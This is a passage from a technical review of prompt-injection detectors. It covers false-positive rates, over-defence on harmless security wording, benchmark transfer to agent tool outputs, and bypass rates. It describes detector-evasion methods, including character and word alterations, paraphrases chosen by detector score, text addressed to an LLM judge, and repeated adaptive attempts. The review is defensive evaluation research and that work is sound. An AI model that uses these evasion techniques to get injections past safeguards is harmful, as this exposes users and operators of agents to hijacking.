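| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it is a poor guide to performance at low FPRs. Prompt Guard has a clearly higher AUC than PIGuard, but PIGuard catches more attacks at a 1% FPR. Prompt Guard catches more at 0.1%, and PIGuard does again at 0.05%, so ranking the two requires a specific FPR. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that rankings also changed across test sets. Neural encoders did best on most of their tests, but a much simpler model that used only words was competitive on harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

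The largest PromptShield model is far ahead of the others, but some of that lead comes from how the models were tested. Its developers trained it on their own benchmark's training data. The evaluation data came from other datasets and used different wording, but it included several of the same attack types. The developers also set the thresholds on the evaluation data, and they say in the paper that they should not have. The results at the lowest FPRs probably depend on very few errors. If about half of the 24,000 evaluation texts were harmless, an FPR of 0.05% would mean about six false alarms.

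Even if these results are accurate, they don't solve the base-rate problem. If 1 in 10,000 texts contained an injection, the largest model would have a precision of 0.9% at an FPR of 1%, and 6% at an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 0.05%, its precision would be just under 9%, and it would miss more than half the attacks.

Screening all of a provider's traffic with one detector can also mean missing more injections in application requests. Jacob and colleagues found that including chats in the training data reduced the detector's false alarms on chats, but at the strictest threshold it caught 53.7% of injections in application requests, compared with 70.9% when chats were left out. A developer who screens only one application's requests may therefore be better off with a detector trained without chats.

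### Over-defence

The formula for precision uses one FPR for all harmless text, but some harmless texts are much more likely to set off a detector than others. For example, a detector may flag a colleague's message that says "please ignore my previous email, the meeting has moved" just because the word "ignore" is common in attacks.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, define over-defence as a detector's tendency to label harmless sentences malicious when they contain words common in prompt injections. A broader definition that also covers harmless text in the form of an attack fits the later evidence better. Li and Liu built a test set, NotInject, to measure the problem and a classifier to reduce it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the classifier under its present name in *PIGuard*.

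To find the trigger words, the researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts. For each word *w* they calculated

Δr(*w*) = R_b(*w*) − R_m(*w*)

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection and R_m its rank in the malicious one. A word that is common in attacks and rare elsewhere has a large positive difference. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed candidates that seemed irrelevant, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. This left 113 words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences that contained one, two or three of them, 113 sentences of each kind, for a total of 339. The researchers checked all of them by hand.

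The first Prompt Guard correctly passed less than 1% of these sentences, or about three of the 339. Two smaller public classifiers passed between 5% and 6%, and ProtectAI v2 passed 57%, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. The comparison is a little misleading because every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3, Meta's general safety model, passed 99.7% of the sentences but caught only 28% of attacks in the researchers' other tests. Prompt Guard's score may also be unfairly low, since many NotInject sentences read like questions from a user and Meta meant the broad "injection" label only for third-party content.

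The proposed remedy is called Mitigating Over-defense for Free. The researchers first trained a classifier on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the classifier flagged showed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of the flagged tokens. The researchers added these sentences to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

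The remedy raised the share of NotInject sentences that the classifier let through from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks it caught from 76% to 77%. Training from scratch was important, because continuing to train the old classifier on the new sentences raised the NotInject result only to 68%. A standard method for reducing this kind of bias did about as well on NotInject, but it cut detection to 66%. Before applying the remedy, the researchers had added 435 attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets to the training data. This improved detection but lowered the NotInject result from 75% to 64%, so training a classifier on more attacks can make it worse on harmless text.

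Li and Liu stress that they did not train on NotInject, but the same model wrote both the corrective sentences and the test sentences, using the same prompt to combine one to three suspicious words. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the classifier learning to recognise this kind of sentence. The finished classifier still flagged about 14% of the ordinary harmless texts in their other tests, far above any rate in the PromptShield comparison.

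False alarms have causes other than single words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that defences react to a text's position and topic as well as to trigger words, and that detectors trained mostly on attacks show the same biases. Length can matter too. *PIShield* (2025), which introduces a competing detector, found extremely high false-positive rates for several existing methods on long harmless documents. One of these, *DataSentinel*, had raised almost no false alarms in its developers' tests.

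### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim's benchmark is the most detailed of these studies of over-defence, and it includes harmless prompts that real people wrote. They tested seven detectors and used a list of hand-written patterns as a baseline. They trained three of the detectors themselves, a logistic regression on word frequencies and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. Two others, from ProtectAI and a project called DeBERTa-PI, were publicly released injection classifiers. The last two were Prompt Guard 2 and a small version of Llama Guard 3, which they classed as general safety models, although Meta built Prompt Guard 2 specifically for injections and jailbreaks.

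The harmless stress set has 1,472 prompts. The researchers took 872 from three public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing them because they concerned security, system prompts, instructions or similar subjects, not because any detector had flagged them. The researchers wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks, including security lessons, fictional role-play and technical documentation. Two annotators independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they disagreed on only one.

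The usual summary score for a detector is F1, which combines precision with recall (the TPR):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector. Because it includes precision, it also depends on the base rate, and 53% of the texts in PIDS-Bench's ordinary test set are injections. The table compares each detector's F1 on that set with the share of harmless stress prompts it flagged, using a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's own default.

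| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Outside prompts flagged | Authored prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

DeBERTa-v3 had the highest F1 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the ordinary test, yet it blocked nearly a third of the outside prompts. The hand-written patterns caught almost no attacks in the ordinary test but still flagged 23% of the stress set, so security vocabulary itself causes some of the false alarms. Shire and Kim warn against ranking all seven detectors together, because differences between the groups may reflect where each threshold was set rather than how well the detectors work.

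They then looked for a threshold that would give their own detectors an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the outside prompts, but found none for any of the three. At the required F1, DeBERTa-v3 flagged at least 22.6% of the outside prompts on average, the word-frequency model 24.1%, and DistilBERT 27.7%. The researchers had trained each encoder five times from different random starting points, and no single run met both targets. The ProtectAI classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the outside prompts, but its F1 was too low, even after they tuned its threshold.

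The threshold makes so little difference because most scores are close to 0 or 1. In one run of DeBERTa-v3, 63% of the harmless stress prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so most of the false alarms had high scores. This also limits another remedy that Akinrele and Gowda discuss, in which a detector passes uncertain cases to a more expensive model or to a person. If "uncertain" means a score between 0.1 and 0.9, only about 5% of these prompts would be passed on.

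Shire and Kim then tried a remedy much like PIGuard's. They added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data and retrained both encoders. On the authored prompts, DeBERTa-v3's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, and DistilBERT's from 48.4% to 1.2%. On the outside prompts, DeBERTa-v3's rate hardly changed, going from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but this varied too much between runs to be convincing. Smaller sets of added prompts gave similar results on the outside prompts, so there was no sign that adding more prompts of this kind would help. F1 on the ordinary test stayed the same.

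DeBERTa-v3's false-alarm rate fell by half on the combined stress set, but the improvement came from the authored prompts, which the added examples resembled. The combined figure alone could therefore make the remedy look more successful than it was. PIGuard's corrective sentences were also very similar to its test, NotInject, so its improvement there is weaker evidence about real traffic. The researchers did not try adding examples that resembled the outside prompts, which might work better.

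Shire and Kim found some of what triggers the detectors. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the outside prompts that contained an explicit instruction-like construction, such as asking the model to play a role or run a script, and 25% of the others. The word-frequency model, whose weights anyone can read, had learned to associate words such as "system", "tool" and "disregard" with attacks. It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking. Shire and Kim offer the same explanation for the encoders only as a hypothesis.

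Some of these errors may stem from the definition of an injection. Role-play attacks make up 15% of the benchmark's injections, so a detector trained on its data learns to treat requests to adopt a persona as suspicious. Many people make such requests in their own chats for ordinary reasons. A classifier that receives only the text has no good way to distinguish these requests from attacks, and rewriting the training data may not change that.

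Shire and Kim say that these are stress rates, not estimates of what an operator would see in use. A deployment's real rate depends on how much of its harmless traffic resembles the stress prompts. As a rough illustration, suppose DeBERTa-v3 flags 31.4% of such texts and 1.2% of everything else. If 1% of an application's harmless texts are of this kind, its overall FPR is about 1.5%, which would make the over-defence hard to notice. At a company's security help desk, the share might be 20%. The overall FPR would then be about 7%, and most of the false alarms would affect people asking about security.

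## Whether benchmark detection rates carry over to deployment

A detector can miss an injection even if the attacker did not try to evade detection, because the text is unlike the detector's training data. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the mix of texts in the training data and the mix that the detector screens in use. For example, a classifier trained on chat prompts may do badly on the calendar records and one-line confirmations that an agent's tools return.

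Training-data overlap can hide this problem during testing. When some test texts, or close copies of them, were also in the training data, a high score may partly reflect familiarity with those texts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper about a small detector, reports that the detector caught 99.9% of injections in a Russian-language test and discloses a training overlap of at least 27.1% for that test.

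### Replaying an agent's tool calls

In October 2026, Liu asked whether scores on public benchmarks predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. Answering this requires tool outputs known to be harmless. For each of its tasks, AgentDojo provides a sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran these calls with no language model and no injections, and recorded each output as an agent would receive it. The 97 tasks produced 339 harmless outputs. The same procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, produced 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks.

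Liu created injected outputs by placing one of AgentDojo's own attacks everywhere an attacker could write and running the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. A simpler method, searching each output for the attack text, had failed because AgentDojo reformats long passages. The search had labelled every output with one common attack as harmless, so correct detections of that attack would have counted as false alarms.

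τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks. Liu added them to product names, which a seller on a marketplace might control, and took the attacks from InjecAgent, a separate collection. The third test was BIPIA, with its emails, tables and coding answers.

The table shows the share of injected texts that both judges and some of the fifteen detectors caught, with thresholds set separately on each benchmark to give a 1% false positive rate.

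| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen, 7 billion) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama, 8 billion) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

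PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Mozilla.ai had concluded in a 2025 comparison that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively, based on BIPIA's email and table tasks. Rankings also differ between the two agent benchmarks, with Prismor far ahead of Sheltron on one and far behind it on the other.

Liu measured the agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, a statistic unrelated to τ-bench. Ignoring ties, it is

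τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of detectors that two benchmarks rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The value was 0.01 for BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 for BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 for the two agent benchmarks. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs, so 0.28 means that the agent benchmarks agree on about 67 pairs and disagree on 38. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with so few detectors the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

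Changing the attack wording affected detection rates less than changing the benchmark did. When Liu used five other attack templates from AgentDojo, Horizon-Labs caught 87.9% of attacks, Prismor 79.4% and PIGuard 7.9%, all fairly close to their earlier results.

Testing only on AgentDojo doesn't reveal some detection gaps, because every injection there tries to make the agent take an action. For example, even Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender miss most injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task.

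The study has other limits. Both agent benchmarks use invented data that is tidier than real web pages, and the replayed calls leave out whatever an agent would retrieve by searching in the wrong place. Attacks in product reviews instead of product names might have favoured different detectors. Liu worked alone and used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. The code is public, so other researchers can check the results, which would be worthwhile because the results strongly contradict earlier comparisons.

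### False alarms on tool outputs

False alarm rates carried over much better than detection rates. The next table gives the share of harmless texts that each detector flagged at its default threshold, and the share of harmless tasks in which it flagged at least one output. Liu counts those tasks as blocked. "Ordinary text" means software documentation, business emails and educational web pages.

| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks | τ-bench outputs | τ-bench tasks |
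|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

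Classifier rankings on the two agent benchmarks agreed more closely for false alarms (Kendall's τ = 0.67) than for detection (τ = 0.28). Prismor is an obvious exception. Results on ordinary text were a poor guide to results on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of the emails and 0.5% of the web pages but would have blocked most tasks on both agent benchmarks.

The AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 outputs each. If PIGuard's false alarms were independent, a rate of 29.5% per output would block roughly 70% of tasks of that length, instead of the 59.8% that Liu measured. Some of the difference probably comes from false alarms clustering in the same tasks, and some from tasks varying in length.

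Formatting causes many of these errors. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, though on a slightly different set of harmless outputs, and the share of injections it caught at its default threshold rose from 73.1% to 74.3%. Changing Sheltron's source label from "other" to "tool result" cut its FPR on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes are easy to make, but they didn't fix detection at strict thresholds. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% FPR. Formatting can also affect how many attacks a detector catches. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that detection fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points when detectors received web pages as Markdown, even though the pages still contained the whole injection.

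### What the detectors had seen before

Liu could check the training data of only two detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, because the other developers haven't published enough of theirs. PIGuard's data includes 1,116 texts from BIPIA, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's developers followed standard practice by using only attacks from the training half, 65 of its 75 text attacks.

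The 95.1% in the table comes from the test half alone. Including both halves gives 97.9%, so leaving out the copied attacks hardly lowers the score. However, the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables. A test can therefore closely resemble a detector's training data even when the two share no attacks.

PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, as short prompts rather than parts of a tool output. Liu could therefore test whether training on an attack helps a detector catch it in a new context. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. The results showed no sign that training on an attack helped, although nine attacks make a small comparison group.

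The Horizon-Labs detector led both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found none of the three attack collections in the five training sources examined. Its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training inputs.

This explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but it fits other detectors less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, although its model card mentions no such training. Liu attributes Prismor's good result on AgentDojo to attacks that give the model explicit commands, much as direct injections do, and this probably explains Prompt Guard 2's result too. The style of the attack therefore seems to affect detection, as well as the text around it. The search also found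 only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrases.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test classifiers by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they train on four fifths of their data, test on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every text has been tested. If they pool several datasets, texts from each end up in both training and testing, so a classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from.

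Fomin avoids this by leaving out one dataset at a time, training the classifier on the others and testing it on the one left out. For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. A random harmless text therefore outscored a random attack in 0.4% of pairs with cross-validation and 8.8% with datasets left out. For probes on three other models, AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Part of the drop may be an artefact, since the second AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in each.

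Fomin also tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets. The best one improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

The next table compares the probe with other detectors at the same false positive rate. "Indirect" covers attacks planted in emails, tables and code, and "agent" covers attacks in tool responses from InjecAgent.

| Detector | FPR | Indirect | Agent |
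|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | Not tested |
| Probe | 0.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 27.4% | Not tested |
| Probe | 3.0% | 60.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 64.9% | 94.5% |

Fomin claims in the introduction that the probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at a matched false positive rate, but in this comparison Prompt Guard 2 catches nearly twice as many as the probes do. Fomin gives no agent result for Prompt Guard 2, saying it can't process the descriptions of an agent's tools, but Liu gave it the tool outputs as plain text.

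The probe's success with agent attacks depends heavily on the model that supplies the activations. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Where it scored highly, it may have been reacting to the unfamiliar format of tool outputs rather than to the attacks. None of the five harmless-only datasets consists of tool outputs, so they don't test whether the probe would flag harmless ones just as readily. Liu's results for ProtectAI v2 show that a detector can do this even if it raises few false alarms on prose.

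Thresholds don't carry over reliably between datasets either. The best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. An operator who picks a threshold using one kind of text may therefore get a very different balance of misses and false alarms on another kind.

Akinrele and Gowda found similar drops in May 2026 with ordinary encoders. They trained a DeBERTa model on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested it on other prompts from the same datasets and on three other datasets. At a 1% FPR, it caught 74% of attacks from the training datasets, but only 34% when harmful requests were mixed with ordinary instructions, 35% when injections were mixed with NotInject's trigger-word sentences, and 10% on a larger injection benchmark. The 74% figure is imprecise because that test had only 40 harmless texts, so a 1% FPR allowed no false alarms.

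LLM Guard, a publicly available tool that runs ProtectAI v2, caught 33% of attacks on the larger injection benchmark at a 5% false positive rate (FPR), more than the models it was compared with. On the set that included NotInject, it caught 0.3%. The harmless texts probably account for much of this difference. When many of them score as high as real attacks, keeping the FPR at 5% requires a threshold so high that the tool misses nearly all attacks. A detection rate at a fixed FPR therefore depends on the harmless texts in a test as much as on the attacks.

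### Rewording a judge's question

Fomin ran Llama-3.1-8B with each of four versions of a judge's instructions on 10,054 texts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless material, to measure how much the wording matters.

| Instructions to the judge | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to classify the text | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mention of indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
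| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Most of the difference between the prompts is a tradeoff between misses and false alarms. The security analyst prompt flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, so it would be useless for the office worker's mailbox. But mentioning indirect injection doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, so some wordings are better on both measures. Fomin had to exclude a fifth version, which asked the judge to reason before answering, because the judge's answers to attack texts ended before they reached a verdict.

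Liu's judge, also Llama-3.1-8B, caught 78.3% of the injections on τ-bench at a 1% false positive rate. The two studies used different texts and questions, and Liu set a threshold on the model's probability of "Yes" instead of using its answer directly. Quoting either 11% or 78% as the detection rate of Llama-3.1-8B would be misleading.

### Prompt Guard 2 in different tests

Published results for the larger Prompt Guard 2 vary even more.

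| Attacks | Measured by | Operating point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password extraction | Fomin | 0.4% FPR | 100% caught |
| Private set of English jailbreaks | Meta | 1% FPR | 97.5% caught |
| AgentDojo | Meta | 3% loss of utility | 81.2% prevented |
| AgentDojo | Liu | 1% FPR | 69.4% caught |
| τ-bench | Liu | 1% FPR | 57.9% caught |
| Public jailbreaks | Fomin | 0.4% FPR | 48.5% caught |
| Indirect injections | Fomin | 0.4% FPR | 37.3% caught |
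| BIPIA | Liu | 1% FPR | 10.4% caught |

*WebAgentGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing detector for web-browsing agents, reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 2.1% of the attacks in one test and that half of its flags were false alarms. A Mozilla.ai documentation page, *Prompt Guard*, lists a recall of 97% on Gandalf, a set of attempts to extract a password, but an F1 of only 0.24 on a general set of injections.

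These results could all be correct. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe the jailbreaks that Prompt Guard 2 targets as explicit, repetitive and rich in patterns, which makes them easier to detect. AgentDojo's attacks are also explicit, whereas many of BIPIA's are plain requests. The 100% result on password extraction may be partly due to the classifier reacting to the system prompt about a secret password, which is identical in all of those samples.

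Meta built its private test from different datasets than it used for training, which should rule out most exact overlap, but the attacks could still be of the same types as those in the training data. Meta says the detection rate is high because prompts similar to known injections reliably get the highest scores.

Detection rates on the same benchmark can differ widely depending on the measure. Meta's AgentDojo figure is the share of attacks prevented when false alarms reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, while Liu's is the share of injected outputs flagged at a 1% false-positive rate. The first Prompt Guard prevented 67.6% of attacks by Meta's measure but caught 9.5% of injected outputs by Liu's. A buyer would therefore learn almost nothing about which detector was better by comparing one vendor's figure of the first kind with another's of the second.

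### Measuring a detector on an operator's own traffic

Liu advises operators to test detectors on their own agent's tool outputs, and the replay method is one way to do this. An operator can run typical tasks in a test environment that nobody else can write to, and record what each tool returns. For the office worker's assistant, the recordings would include calendars, mailbox search results and confirmations of sent mail, in the exact format the detector will receive.

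Recorded traffic from real users is more varied, but it may contain private data and the occasional real injection. If only about 1 in 10,000 texts contains an injection, labeling every text harmless will barely distort a false positive rate near 1%. Checking the flagged texts by hand would catch most of the labeling errors that matter.

The number of harmless texts limits how low an FPR the operator can confirm. If a detector's true FPR is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent texts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit of

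*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but its true false-alarm rate on such outputs could still be as high as 0.9%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms, and more if many are near copies of each other.

The operator should choose the threshold on one part of this data and measure the FPR on the rest. Splitting by date or by task is safer than splitting at random, which could put identical confirmations in both parts. Counting the tasks with at least one flag shows how much the detector would disrupt users.

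To measure detection, the operator can insert known attacks into the fields that strangers control, replay the same calls, and compare the outputs with the clean ones. The attacks should include attempts to alter answers and introduce unrelated tasks, as well as attempts to trigger unwanted actions. Akinrele and Gowda also recommend reporting results separately for short texts, harmless texts with suspicious vocabulary, and explicit injections, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. It also helps to ask the developer what the detector was trained on and to prefer test attacks that it can't have seen.

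Two remedies are available if the results are poor. Meta suggests fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on the application's own data, which addresses distribution shift but requires fresh data for the next test. Akinrele and Gowda suggest calibration, which adjusts scores to behave more like true probabilities. One method they mention, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number. This doesn't change how the texts rank, so it can make a threshold easier to interpret but can't raise the detection rate at a given FPR.

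The measurements also go out of date. If the operator connects the assistant to a new tool, or an existing tool changes the format of its records, the detector is again screening text that nobody has tested it on.

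## What bypass rates count and what has been measured

The detection rates so far come from tests in which nobody tried to hide an attack from the detector. Researchers who do try usually report a bypass rate or an attack success rate. Both terms can mean at least four things, so one experiment can produce very different numbers.

### Four quantities

Suppose a researcher alters 1,000 injections and the detector labels 720 of them harmless. The raw evasion rate would be 72%. This rate measures only the detector's labels, not what the texts would do to a model.

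Some of those 720 texts may owe nothing to the alteration. If the detector missed 300 of the 1,000 before anyone altered them, and still misses all 300, the alteration has hidden 420 of the 700 texts that the detector used to catch. The evasion rate among texts caught before alteration is therefore 60%. In general, if the detector misses a share *m* of the texts before alteration and a share *e* afterwards, and no text becomes easier to catch, this rate is

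(*e* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

It measures the effect of the alteration, while the raw rate measures what the operator has to cope with.

The end-to-end attack success rate counts only the attacks that get past the detector and also achieve the attacker's goal. If 40% of the 720 evading texts still work on the model, 288 of the 1,000 attacks succeed, or 28.8%:

P(success) = P(evades) × P(works | evades) = 0.72 × 0.40 = 0.288

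The 40% has to be measured on the texts that evade detection. A researcher who instead multiplies the original attacks' success rate by 72% assumes that altering a text doesn't change whether a model follows it.

The fourth quantity is the share of targets that an attacker breaches within the number of attempts the researcher allows. It can be far higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

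### Fixed alterations

Raw evasion is the easiest of these to measure because it requires only a detector and some texts. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, measured it for six detectors, including products from Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. They used 476 injection prompts from a public dataset and 78 jailbreaks. They altered each text with 20 automated methods, 12 that changed its characters and eight that changed its words. They tested one detector only on jailbreaks, so their injection results cover five.

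On average across the methods in each class, the five detectors labelled between 20% and 88% of the injections harmless after character changes, and between 3% and 95% after word changes. A detector's result for one class was a poor predictor of its result for the other. The detector that missed 88% after character changes missed only 15% after word changes. The study tested two versions of one product, and the newer version missed 20% after character changes, down from 77% for the older one, but still missed 68% after word changes.

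The researchers ran the detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini, but they counted an attack as successful if the detector labelled it harmless, regardless of how the model responded. These rates therefore don't measure harm. The researchers argue that language models can still read heavily altered text, which is often true, but some of the altered prompts may no longer have worked as attacks. The successes could also include texts that the detector would have missed without any alteration.

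On the other hand, an attacker could beat these averages by picking the best method for each target. The results are also fairly old. Hackett and colleagues first reported the problem to the developers in February 2024, and Meta has since replaced the version of Prompt Guard that they tested.

### Whether evading texts still work

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured both how often injections evaded detectors and how often they worked on a model. The study placed 210 injections from BIPIA in emails and tables, then asked two small open models to summarise the documents. With no detector, about two in five injections worked. The detectors included ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, with thresholds set to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. The attacks these two detectors missed worked 38% to 44% of the time, and the attacks they caught would have worked 37% to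 46% of the time. The study found no sign that they were better at catching attacks that would have worked.

Biswas then had a language model paraphrase 91 of the injections, using each detector's score to choose among the paraphrases. The miss rate rose from 59% to 99% for one detector and from 65% to 87% for the other. The first detector had caught 37 of the original texts but only one of the paraphrases, so at least 36 of those 37 (97%) evaded it once paraphrased. By the same reasoning, at least 63% of the texts the second detector had originally caught evaded it once paraphrased.

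The paraphrases were much less effective as attacks. The originals worked on the smaller model 38.5% of the time, while the paraphrases worked 15.4% of the time for one detector and 19.8% for the other. The shares that both evaded the detector and worked were 15.4% and 16.5%, respectively.

Biswas emphasises that a simple program turned about one injection in six into a working attack that the detectors passed. However, between 23% and 29% of the full set of 210 unaltered injections evaded the same detectors and worked on the same model. The sets aren't identical, but the paraphrasing seems to have raised the share of injections that evaded the detectors to as much as 99% while lowering the share that evaded them and also worked.

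This loss of function is not a reliable defence. The program chose paraphrases only by the detector's score, without checking whether they still worked. An attacker could check, and could leave alone any text that already evaded the detector. The loss also varied. In one category of 13 attacks, about three quarters of the paraphrases chosen against one of the detectors still worked.

The missed attacks also received confidently benign scores, averaging roughly 0.001 to 0.007 in the cases with enough misses to measure. Any missed attack had to score low, because Biswas's thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028, but most weren't close to the threshold. A system that sent only uncertain cases to a person would therefore send almost none of these attacks for review, and the same is true of Shire and Kim's confident false alarms.

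A change that helps an attack evade one detector can make it easier for another to catch. Biswas added text addressed to the detector to about 210 malicious inputs. An LLM judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%, apparently because the judge partly followed the text. The miss rates of two encoders fell from 56% to 4% and from 68% to 19%, because the added text resembled the attacks they had been trained to recognise. This was a small test with one judge, but it supports the concern that LLM judges are themselves vulnerable to injection.

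### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success therefore has the same form as the chance of a false alarm during a long task:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In the invented example, one attempt succeeds 28.8% of the time, and five attempts would succeed at least once 82% of the time. Over 100 attempts, an attacker has a 99.4% chance of at least one success if *p*, the success rate per attempt, is 5%, and a 9.5% chance if *p* is 0.1%.

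The formula assumes that every target is equally vulnerable and that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Suppose instead that an attack always works on 5% of targets and never on the others. Then 100 attempts on each target breach the same 5% as one attempt. Differences between targets therefore make the real breach rate lower than the formula predicts, and learning makes it higher.

Published figures for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, provide a partial test. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that earlier model. VentureBeat took its figures for Opus 4.6 from the system card, Anthropic's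 report on its tests of the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
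| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

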